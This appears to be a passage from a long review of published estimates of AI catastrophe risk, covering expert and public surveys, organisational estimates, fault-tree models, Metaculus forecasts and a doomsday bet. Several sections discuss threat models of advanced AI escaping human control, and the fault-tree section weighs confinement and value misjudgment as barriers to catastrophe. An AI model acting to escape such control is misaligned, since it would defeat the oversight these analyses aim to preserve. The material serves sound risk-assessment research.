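- in the next 10 to 25 years: 6 fellows (7.5%)
- in more than 25 years: 54 fellows (67.5%)
- never: 20 fellows (25%)

Respondents to the survey in Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, included the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a description that covered the 92.5% who had chosen one of the last two answers. Other writers repeated the conclusion. A 2017 blog post on AI ethics, *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate*, cited the article to support its statement that most mainstream researchers thought the "doomsday concerns" unfounded.

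The conclusion does not follow, because Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably put the risk from it at zero. The other 60 expected superintelligence eventually and could have put the risk anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 80 could have been anywhere from 0% to 75%.

Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger, was among the 54 who answered "more than 25 years". In November 2016, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and one of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the experts in his polls did. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom believed that superintelligence was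 a threat. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that by the same logic people should ignore climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were not neutral. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute described Dafoe as one of its research associates when it announced their reply. But readers can check their main objection for themselves by reading Etzioni's question.

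Timing matters for estimates with a short horizon, and 74 of the 80 fellows expected no superintelligence before 2041. They were right that it would not arrive in the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. But concluding that nobody needs to worry yet also requires assuming that people could make superintelligence safe in the time that remains. The two sides disagreed about this, and the poll did not cover it. Two supporters of safety research had explained the point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start early because they thought the work would take several decades.

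In a later article, Etzioni gave a better reason for waiting. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he listed developments he expected to see before human-level AI, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. If such warning signs came early enough, it could be reasonable to wait for them even if the eventual risk were large. A poll about dates does little to show how much warning they would give.

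The poll has problems even as a forecast of dates, because "When do you think" does not specify a probability. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 60% chance of arriving later would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would someone certain it was centuries away. Walsh thought the answers looked similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey if the fellows had meant the date by which superintelligence was 90% likely. But he also thought the question was too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

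Dafoe and Russell also reported a figure that is not in Müller and Bostrom's paper. More than half of the most-cited authors in that earlier poll gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Most of that 15% may have been for "on balance bad", so the figure does not show how likely the typical respondent in that group thought catastrophe was.

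In a response printed beneath the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he defended his poll as "unique data" on the risk of AI. He did not address the objection that he had asked only about timing.

### The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey that did ask about danger. The team invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 524 (20%) responded. The survey ran mostly in September and October 2019, but a technical error had left some questions off some participants' forms, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. They also wrote again to the 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied.

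Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run effects, which had the same wording and five outcomes as in 2016. The medians for the first four outcomes were close to those from 2016: 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad". For "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median fell from 5% to 2% and the mean from 9% to 7%.

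Researchers may not have become less worried. The team turned each person's answers into a score from −2 (certainly extremely bad) to 2 (certainly extremely good). The average rose from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That test covered all five outcomes together, so it does not show whether the fall in the last outcome was due to chance. Sixty-eight people answered the question in both years, and their average score hardly moved, from 0.48 to 0.47. A large shift in the field's opinion would probably have shown up among them.

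The definition had also changed. The newly invited researchers considered "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier test than HLMI, and machines that outdo a typical worker may well seem less dangerous than ones that outdo everybody at everything. The people recontacted from 2016 answered using the old definition, and their 2019 answers were somewhat gloomier than those of the new respondents (an average score of 0.48, against 0.63). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups differed in other ways, but it is in the direction one would expect if the definition mattered.

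The gap between the median and the mean was wider than in 2016. At least half of the respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 2% or less, so a minority must have given much higher figures to bring the mean up to 7%. The team thought the 11% who put all their probability on the two good outcomes might be overconfident.

The 2019 median of 2% shows that at least some researchers use the numbers between 0% and 5%, which is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers in 2016 wrote 5% because it was the smallest round number above zero. However, a median that can fall by more than half while the same people's overall views don't change is not a very precise measurement.

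Like the 5%, the 2% is a conditional estimate with no deadline. The respondents' combined forecast gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, so the simple calculation used for the 2016 survey gives

0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%,

compared with 2.5% from the 2016 medians. With the mean of 7%, the result is 3.5%, compared with 4.5%. All the doubts about that calculation apply here too. The figure also came out late. The team published it in June 2022, more than two years after *The Precipice*.

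### What Americans expected in 2018

The 2019 survey's supplementary material at one point describes the median as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", as if it were a share of respondents. The best-known figure from the main survey of the American public is an actual share of respondents. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that 12% of American adults expected high-level machine intelligence to be extremely bad for humanity.

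The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for them between 6 and 14 June 2018 and matched these down to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They asked people to suppose that it "could be developed one day" and to choose one description of its overall long-run impact. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the weighted results:

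| Expected impact on humanity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The 12% represents 231 people, or about 14% of respondents who expressed an opinion. The answer included the word "possibly", so someone could choose it while thinking that extinction itself was unlikely.

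The share of people who expect an outcome can be very different from the probability they give it. If 100 people each saw a 12% chance of an extremely bad outcome and thought a good one much more likely, none of them would choose "extremely bad", so the share would be zero. If 12 of the 100 instead saw a 40% chance of an extremely bad outcome and considered it the most likely of the five, while the other 88 saw no chance, the share would be 12%. The average probability would be 4.8% and the median would be zero.

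Leaving aside the people who did not know, and assuming that everyone else chose the outcome they thought most likely, the average probability of disaster could be anywhere from 2.4% to nearly 56%. The 12% who chose disaster must each have given it at least 20%, because the largest of five probabilities that add up to 100% cannot be smaller than that. If they gave it exactly 20% and everyone else gave it zero, the average is 2.4%. If they were certain of disaster and everyone else put its chance at just under 50%, the average is nearly 56%. These limits may not hold if some people did not choose the most likely outcome. Someone torn between paradise and extinction, for example, might have ticked "more or less neutral" as a sort of average.

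The 12% is the share of the public who ticked "extremely bad", while the 9% from the 2016 survey is the mean probability researchers gave to such a result, so the two are not comparable. A fairer comparison is with the share of researchers who would have ticked "extremely bad" on the public's form. Only 3% of the 2016 respondents gave it a probability of 50% or more. Some who gave it 30% or 40% might have ticked it too, so the share could have been higher than 3%, but the public was probably more pessimistic than the researchers.

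Zhang and Dafoe reached the same conclusion by putting both groups on the scale from −2 to 2. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. The 0.08 looks like a mistake, because the published means for the 2016 survey work out to 0.52, which is also the figure in the 2022 paper. The gap was therefore wider than they reported.

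Of the respondents, 34% expected harm from human-level AI, 27% expected good, and the rest chose "neutral" or did not know. MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* (2019) slightly overstated this finding when it said that the public thought human-level AI "likely to cause more harm than good".

Two other questions in the survey did ask for probabilities, but the answers warrant caution. In one, 778 people read that some worry that AI failures in the military or in critical infrastructure could kill at least 10% of all humans. They judged how likely this "governance challenge" was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. The median answer was 40–60%. The typical American is unlikely to have seen an even chance of such a catastrophe by 2028. Respondents more likely had ordinary accidents in mind, or were answering about the general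 problem of unreliable systems.

In the other question, 573 people judged the chance that AI would cause widespread harm somewhere in the world within ten years. Taking the midpoint of each answer range gives an average of about 44%. AI still ranked among the less likely and less damaging of the survey's 15 global risks. Together, the answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen within the decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had favored the middle of the scale, and they warned against reading the percentages literally.

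Zhang and Dafoe nevertheless used these figures to derive a conditional estimate. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. Assuming that AI could do such harm only after reaching that level, they calculated that the implied risk given its arrival was 80% (roughly 44% divided by 54%). This is the highest figure that anyone could take from these polls, but also the weakest, because it depends on the literal reading they had warned against and because a "significant negative impact" on a tenth of the world's population could be far milder than an existential catastrophe.

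### Polls about dates and jobs

Several other polls of specialists from these years contain nothing about catastrophe. In early 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and 548 readers of a news website about the risk of unemployment, asking them which of 70 occupations machines might take over within two decades. The median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and the median reader gave the same chance by 2039.

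*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague in the summer of 2018. The researchers collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it would be able to do 99% of them. Fifteen respondents indicated that at least one of the scenarios would never happen.

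Such polls can supply only the timing half of an unconditional estimate.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | What they were asked | Probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's poll | March 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | When superintelligence will arrive | No |
| Walsh | January–February 2017 | 301 specialists and 548 readers of a news website | Which jobs are at risk, and when human-level AI will arrive | No |
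| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Which of five long-run outcomes they expect | No; 12% is a share of people |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 people at AI conferences | When AI will be able to do most paid tasks | No |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | September 2019 to March 2020 | 373 machine learning researchers | How likely each of five outcomes is, if human-level AI exists | Yes; median 2%, mean 7%, with no deadline |

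## Figures from organisations' reports and from risk models

Some organisations published figures without polling anyone. The earliest, published a month after the Puerto Rico conference, was a 0–10% chance that AI would end civilisation within a century. Others came from groups deciding where to give money or which careers to recommend. A few risk analysts tried to calculate the probability of catastrophe from the probabilities of the events that could lead to it, as engineers do for nuclear reactor accidents.

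### The Global Challenges Foundation's 0–10%

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, published the report *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thanked Toby Ord, Vincent Müller and Anders Sandberg, among others, for their input.

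They gave each risk two probabilities, one for an "infinite impact" and one for an "infinite threshold". An infinite impact means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. An infinite threshold is a lesser disaster that could set off a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. The term "infinite impact" is a little narrower than "existential catastrophe", since it seems to leave out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control of their affairs to machines.

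| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
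| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |

The estimates cover the next 100 years for every risk except climate change. Pamlin and Armstrong found no estimates for two other risks, global system collapse and bad global governance.

Armstrong wrote the descriptions of the twelve risks and Pamlin wrote the rest, including the chapter on probabilities, so the 0–10% range is not Armstrong's personal estimate, which was higher. An endnote cites two sources for the range, the 2008 Oxford survey and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel and its readers' comments. The chapter contains no calculation deriving the range from these sources. The 2008 survey's medians for superintelligent AI were 10% for a million deaths and 5% for extinction, and many of the experts Kruel had interviewed earlier gave answers near zero, so the range may simply cover most of the estimates available at the time.

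Pamlin's chapter describes the estimates as ranging from rigorous calculations, for asteroids, to "guesstimates by interested experts", for AI. It also rates each risk on how well people understand the sequence of events leading to disaster and on how much data exists, and it names AI as the risk people know least about. Pamlin added that the existing estimates for AI came from a small group that included many people with a passion for the subject.

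AI is the only risk in the table with the same figure in both columns. Pamlin explained that most experts expected any AI capable of passing the threshold to be capable of an infinite impact too, because it would quickly escape control. A pandemic, by contrast, could kill two billion people and leave roads, power stations and farmland intact for the survivors. In the 2008 survey, the medians for a billion deaths from AI and for extinction were also equal, but this is not independent support because that survey is one of the two sources.

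The range is too wide to be much help in ranking AI against the other dangers. All the other infinite-impact figures in the table add up to about 0.14%. AI is more than thirty times as dangerous as the rest together if its true figure is 5%, but only level with nanotechnology and synthetic biology if it is 0.01%. Nothing in the chapter makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends, so it gives no reason to use the midpoint of 5% as a single estimate.

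Another problem with the comparison with nanotechnology is that conference participants in the 2008 survey gave AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology the same median probability of causing extinction by 2100, 5%. Pamlin cites that survey, among other sources, for nanotechnology too, but the nanotechnology figure is 0.01%, while the figure for AI is up to 10%, a thousand times higher. Synthetic biology is also at 0.01%, although the survey's median for extinction by the worst engineered pandemic was 2%. There may have been good reasons to discount those medians.

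Pamlin chose a 100-year horizon because yearly figures make rare events look negligible. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634). This reasoning works well for asteroids, where the risk is about the same every year, but poorly for AI. The danger from AI would be almost nil until somebody built a sufficiently capable machine, and might then be very high for a short time.

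The numbers were meant to start a discussion. Pamlin suspected that people ignored these risks partly because nobody had put figures on them. The executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* calls the figures "placeholder estimates", to be improved with expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations.

### What 80,000 Hours needed a number for

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation within the effective altruism movement, compares the world's problems to work out where one more person or donation would do the most good. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced the organisation's first full profile of AI risk that April, shortly after AlphaGo's victory. The announcement mentioned a "significant chance" of superintelligence this century but gave no figure for the danger.

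In the 2017 version of the 80,000 Hours profile on AI risk, Robert Wiblin wrote that the organisation saw a 1–10% chance that machine intelligence would cause a "serious catastrophe" within 100 years. The estimate is unconditional. Wiblin did not define "serious", so the figure may include disasters from which humanity would recover. The profile drew on interviews with about ten people, including Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and the head of MIRI, most of whom worked on AI risk or funded such work. It contains no calculation of the 1–10%.

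*Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another version of the profile, in which the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" over the same period is "something like 10%". In that version, the event is graver and its probability is at the top of the 2017 range.

A second 80,000 Hours figure from 2017 often appears in the same lists. In an article about extinction in general, the organisation put the chance that humans die out in the next century at probably 3% or more. The figure cannot serve as an estimate for AI because it is a lower bound and covers every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

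A range of 1–10% for the risk was narrow enough for 80,000 Hours to compare AI with other problems. The organisation scored each problem on three logarithmic scales, on which two points represented a factor of ten. AI got 15 out of 16 for the size of the problem, 8 out of 12 for how neglected it was and 4 out of 8 for how easily people could make progress, a total of 27. Moving the risk from 1% to 10% would shift that total by only two points, so any problem that trailed by three or more would stay behind AI at either end of the range.

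Wiblin's notes on the other two scores give the figures needed to express this in money. About $10 million a year was going into the problem, and 80,000 Hours thought that doubling the effort would remove around 1% of the existing risk. Suppose that doubling the effort means spending another $10 million a year for fifty years, or $500 million, and that the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017.

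- If the risk is 1%, the money lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. That prevents 750,000 deaths on average, at about $670 each.
- If the risk is 10%, the money lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. That prevents 7.5 million deaths on average, at about $67 each.

The best charities in global health needed a few thousand dollars to save a life. AI safety is more cost-effective at both ends of the range, even without counting future generations, whom 80,000 Hours did count. A donor who accepted the other assumptions would therefore reach the same conclusion whether the risk was 2% or 7%.

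The other assumptions matter just as much. If doubling the effort removed only 0.1% of the risk, the cost at the low end would be $6,700 per death prevented, and global health would be more cost-effective. Wiblin admitted that nobody knew how fast research could make progress, so the 1% in that calculation was at least as uncertain as the risk itself. The estimate also mixes two kinds of doubt. Someone choosing a career may reasonably care only about the total of the three scores, but the ranking doesn't show how worried to be.

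### Open Philanthropy's timeline

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made its most prominent numerical estimate about when powerful AI might arrive. In May 2016 its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) that the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years was at least 10%.

Transformative AI means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or most of its wages, at a similar cost to human workers. Or it could itself be the main cause of the upheaval, for example through surveillance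 or autonomous weapons. Transformative AI is a less demanding standard than HLMI, because a machine could transform science and still be bad at many other things.

Karnofsky was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough possible investigation would also arrive at a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would arrive at one of at least 1%. Both figures are lower bounds on the same probability, not best guesses, so quoting the 10% as Open Philanthropy's forecast leaves out the "at least".

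Surveys played a small part in the estimate. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, whom Open Philanthropy trusted most, gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level machines. But Karnofsky believed that replies to such polls were mostly off the cuff, and he relied more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet manage. The list was not obviously long, and many of the problems on it looked as though they might share a solution. The combined opinions of its compilers pointed to a 10% chance or more.

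This procedure was more careful than a twelve-minute questionnaire, but outsiders could not check it because the discussions were private and the list was unpublished. The three advisers were also Karnofsky's friends, and he acknowledged the risk of relying on them. To show that he was not simply avoiding small numbers, he named other developments, such as laboratory-grown meat that could compete with conventional meat, to which he gave a probability of 5% or less over the same twenty years, ending in May 2036.

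Karnofsky's post excluded risk, which he took up in a companion post for what was then GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project. He described the danger in words rather than numbers. His "rough impression" was that, allowing for the precautions people would take, a globally catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood" but might still be likely enough to matter a great deal. He treated deliberate misuse as a separate danger. He had met very large differences of opinion about accidents and thought he might change his mind within a year.

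A reader who wants a percentage has to supply the missing half. Combining Karnofsky's lower bound with the 5% from the 2016 survey gives

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%,

as the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 and eventually turns out extremely badly. The result is shaky, because the 5% was an answer about HLMI and transformative AI could be much less capable. For Open Philanthropy's purposes such a figure was hardly necessary. Like 80,000 Hours, it was choosing among causes, and it judged that a 10% chance of so large a change was enough to make AI a priority for the year.

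### Fault trees

Risk analysts' standard way to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened is to split it into smaller events and combine their probabilities. One common form of this method is the fault tree, which nuclear engineers use to study how a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes it as a deductive method, meaning it starts from the failure and works backwards to the causes.

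The analyst writes the disaster at the top of the tree and its immediate causes below it. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes when any one would be enough. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until the events are simple enough to estimate directly, then works back up the tree to calculate the probability of the disaster. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that the events already counted have happened. At an OR gate with two independent causes of probability *p* and *q*, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

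Barrett and Baum (2016) applied this method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. Both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, and Seth Baum had helped Pamlin with the method for choosing the twelve risks. Their tree concerns a superintelligence that arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself. It covers the machine's properties and its developers' actions, and marks places where somebody could intervene. They drew its structure from the existing literature and offered it as a basis for later estimates.

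The following year, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used a model of this kind to study a dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a developer of general AI who thought Bostrom's fears overdone. They picked out three points on which the two men differed:

- how well humans could evaluate an AI's values
- how well humans could create an AI with values they would consider desirable
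- whether an AI might develop such values for itself

A small tree built around these three points shows how the method works. It is much simpler than the published model, and all its percentages are illustrative and do not come from Bostrom, Goertzel or the paper.

| Event | Worried expert | Relaxed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence within 100 years | 50% | 50% |
| People fail to give it desirable values | 80% | 20% |
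| It does not develop desirable values for itself | 90% | 30% |
| People wrongly judge its values to be safe | 60% | 20% |
| Somebody would run it even after a warning | 10% | 10% |

A catastrophe requires the first three events, and it also requires that nobody stops the machine. That last condition is an OR gate, because the machine gets through if people misjudge it or if somebody ignores the warning. For the worried expert the gate gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and for the relaxed expert 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The totals are

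worried: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.23, or 23%

relaxed: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.0084, or 0.8%.

The two experts agree about when superintelligence might come, and they differ by no more than a factor of four on any single line. Their totals differ by a factor of 27 because these differences are multiplied together. Baum and colleagues similarly concluded, from what they called an "initial quantitative analysis", that allowing for variation in expert judgment can have a large effect on the estimated risk.

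The result also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Averaging the two totals gives 12%, while averaging the answers line by line and then running the tree once gives 7%. The first method amounts to assuming that one of the two experts is right about everything, and the second to using a hypothetical third expert whose every answer falls between theirs. A group that reports a single figure from such a model has to choose one of these methods.

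A fault tree can also show which precautions would help most. The example has two routes to disaster, one through misjudgment and one through recklessness, and both pass through the second and third lines of the table. If people could reliably give an AI desirable values, both routes would close. Perfect tests of its values would close only the misjudgment route, and the worried expert's estimate of the risk would still be 3.6%.

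Baum and colleagues examined one precaution in detail, confining an AI to a restricted environment. They found that the best strength of confinement depended on the balance between the first two points of disagreement. A plausible reason is that confinement gives people time to examine an AI but makes it harder to teach it good values through ordinary contact. If, for the worried expert, confinement lowered the chance of misjudgment from 60% to 40% and raised the chance of failing to teach good values from 80% to 90%, the total would fall from 23% to 19%. If, for the relaxed expert, it lowered the chance of misjudgment from 20% to 10% but raised the chance of failing to teach good values from 20% to 40%, the total would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. The two experts could therefore recommend opposite policies even though both want to prevent a catastrophe.

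Each input in the table is still a judgment of the kind the surveys collected, and several are harder to make than a single overall guess. A tree also includes only the routes that someone thought of. Barrett and Baum's tree omits wars fought with AI weapons and any gradual loss of control to machines that do not improve themselves, so a total calculated from it would underestimate the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole.

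Multiplication brings its own errors, and these can push the answer in either direction. If two safeguards each fail half the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 25% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, perhaps because nobody understands how the AI works, the figure is close to 50%. Long chains tend to produce low totals. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, and it is easy to write 80% for the tenth step while forgetting that the nine before it have by then already gone wrong. (Ord's later breakdown avoided most of this by using only two steps.)

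It is hard to justify preferring a fault tree's total to the median of a good survey. The method is more useful for finding out why two people disagree, since it can trace a gap between 23% and 0.8% to particular beliefs that they can debate. Barrett and Baum also hoped that it would guide decisions, but ten years later *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported that it was still difficult to use analyses of catastrophic AI risk directly to prioritise safety measures.

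## Forecasting sites and a bet on the end of the world

Surveys and fault trees record people's estimates at a single time, while forecasting websites let people update their forecasts whenever they like and score them for accuracy. In November 2017 one such site, Metaculus, opened a question about human extinction, on which the typical forecast has been about 1%. In January of that year an economist had made a $100 bet with a well-known pessimist about AI, which seems at first to imply a probability of a third or more. Both figures are hard to interpret, partly because nobody would be alive after an extinction to score the forecasts or collect the money.

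### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, started Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability for a predefined event. The site combines the answers in two ways. The "Community Prediction" is a median in which recent forecasts count for more. For the "Metaculus Prediction", the site gives more weight to people who did well on earlier questions, then moves the result further from 50% to correct for biases that forecasters tend to share.

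Recent forecasts can get much more weight than older ones. One formula the site has used numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest twelve forecasts have about half the total weight. If most people answer a question once and never update, the community figure therefore depends heavily on the few who forecast recently.

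In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) classify Metaculus as a play-money prediction market. Metaculus rejects the label because its users state probabilities directly rather than trading with one another.

### The extinction question

A user called jzima (2017) wrote the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* The answer is yes if no humans are living on Earth on 1 January 2100. On 18 February 2018, when 96 people had taken part, the median was 1%. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for 3 July 2019.

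At that time the site accepted no forecast below 1%, so the median was the lowest answer anyone could give. At least half of the forecasters (counting the recent ones for more) had chosen it, and some of them may have meant one in a million. The mean was higher because the rest gave larger numbers, but the two figures together do not show how large. Among 100 forecasters with equal weight, either of these patterns would produce a median of 1% and a mean of about 8%:

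- 92 people say 1% and 8 people say 88%.
- 51 people say 1% and 49 people say 15%.

In the first case, a few people are almost certain of doom, or are joking, and it would be reasonable to ignore them. In the second, nearly half the crowd sees a serious danger. The 8% might therefore come from just eight people, even when it is quoted as the view of Metaculus forecasters as a whole.

The question covers extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so the median forecaster's probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was at most 1%. The 5% from the 2016 survey is a conditional estimate with no deadline, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

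The 2008 Oxford survey's median of 19% is a better comparison, because it was also for extinction from all causes before 2100. The two questions were worded too similarly for the wording to explain much of the gap. But the respondents differed, since those at Oxford were already interested in global catastrophes, while Metaculus users forecast a wide range of events, from elections to rocket launches. Unpacking bias may also have raised the Oxford figure.

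The Metaculus figure has hardly changed since. Sempere (2021) recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 7% in March 2021, in *Fixed typos*, a correction to a collection of forecasts. The community figure was again 1% in October 2025, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts.

### The Ragnarök series

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, a Metaculus user, began a set of questions that singles out AI. He described it in *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), named after the end of the world in Norse myth. The series breaks the problem into steps. The table shows the steps for AI, with medians from autumn 2024. Those medians are too late to show what forecasters believed before *The Precipice*, but they illustrate how the series works.

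| Question | Opened | Median, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the world's population fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100? | 11 October 2018 | 30% |
| If there is such a catastrophe, will AI be the cause? | 13 October 2018 | 35% |
| If AI causes one, will it reduce the population by at least 95%? | 13 January 2019 | 68% |

Multiplying the first two steps gives the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI:

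0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

Including the third gives the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity:

0.105 × 0.68 = 0.071, or 7.1%.

A 7% chance of near-extinction from AI alone can be consistent with a 1% chance of extinction from all causes, because a 95% fall from eight billion would leave 400 million people alive. In October 2025, the 44 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below 400 million. Multiplying 7.1% by 22% gives about 1.6%, which is not far from 1%.

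The chain of forecasts is fragile, however. Different people answered each question, so the product is not any one person's opinion. Metaculus's forecast for the last step had also fallen from 68% to 22% by August 2025, which alone would reduce the chance of near-extinction from 7.1% to 2.3%. The result also depends on the method of combining forecasts. When Besiroglu used the versions weighted by track record, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was 3.1% in June 2022 and 6.2% in September 2023.

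### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, agreed to bet on whether AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had been warning for years that it could. Caplan, who had won every public bet he had made, thought this worry "fanciful".

A pessimist who wins a bet on the end of the world cannot collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012, in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays the money plus an extra amount if the world still exists when the bet ends.

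Caplan (2017) published the terms. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030. Several clauses deal with awkward cases:

- If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", the world has not ended. Caplan therefore wins even if machines have taken permanent control.
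- Caplan also wins if somebody keeps control of an AI and deliberately uses it to end the world. He does not win if somebody builds one and simply turns it loose.
- If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs.

Technically, Caplan would also win the bet if an asteroid killed everyone. He said he would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause.

To see what the price implies, suppose that Yudkowsky cares only about money and invests the $100 for 13 years at a real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation). If *p* is the probability that AI ends the world in time, he expects to pay back $200 × (1 − *p*). He breaks even when

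100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

| Real interest rate | Value of the $100 by 2030, in 2017 dollars | Probability of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about zero |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet is good for Yudkowsky if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%, and for Caplan if he puts it lower. At 5.5%, Yudkowsky could repay the debt out of his investment returns even if the world did not end. Caplan recognized this and called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought higher rates were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. Taking the bet shows only that Caplan's own probability was below about 35%, which was already clear.

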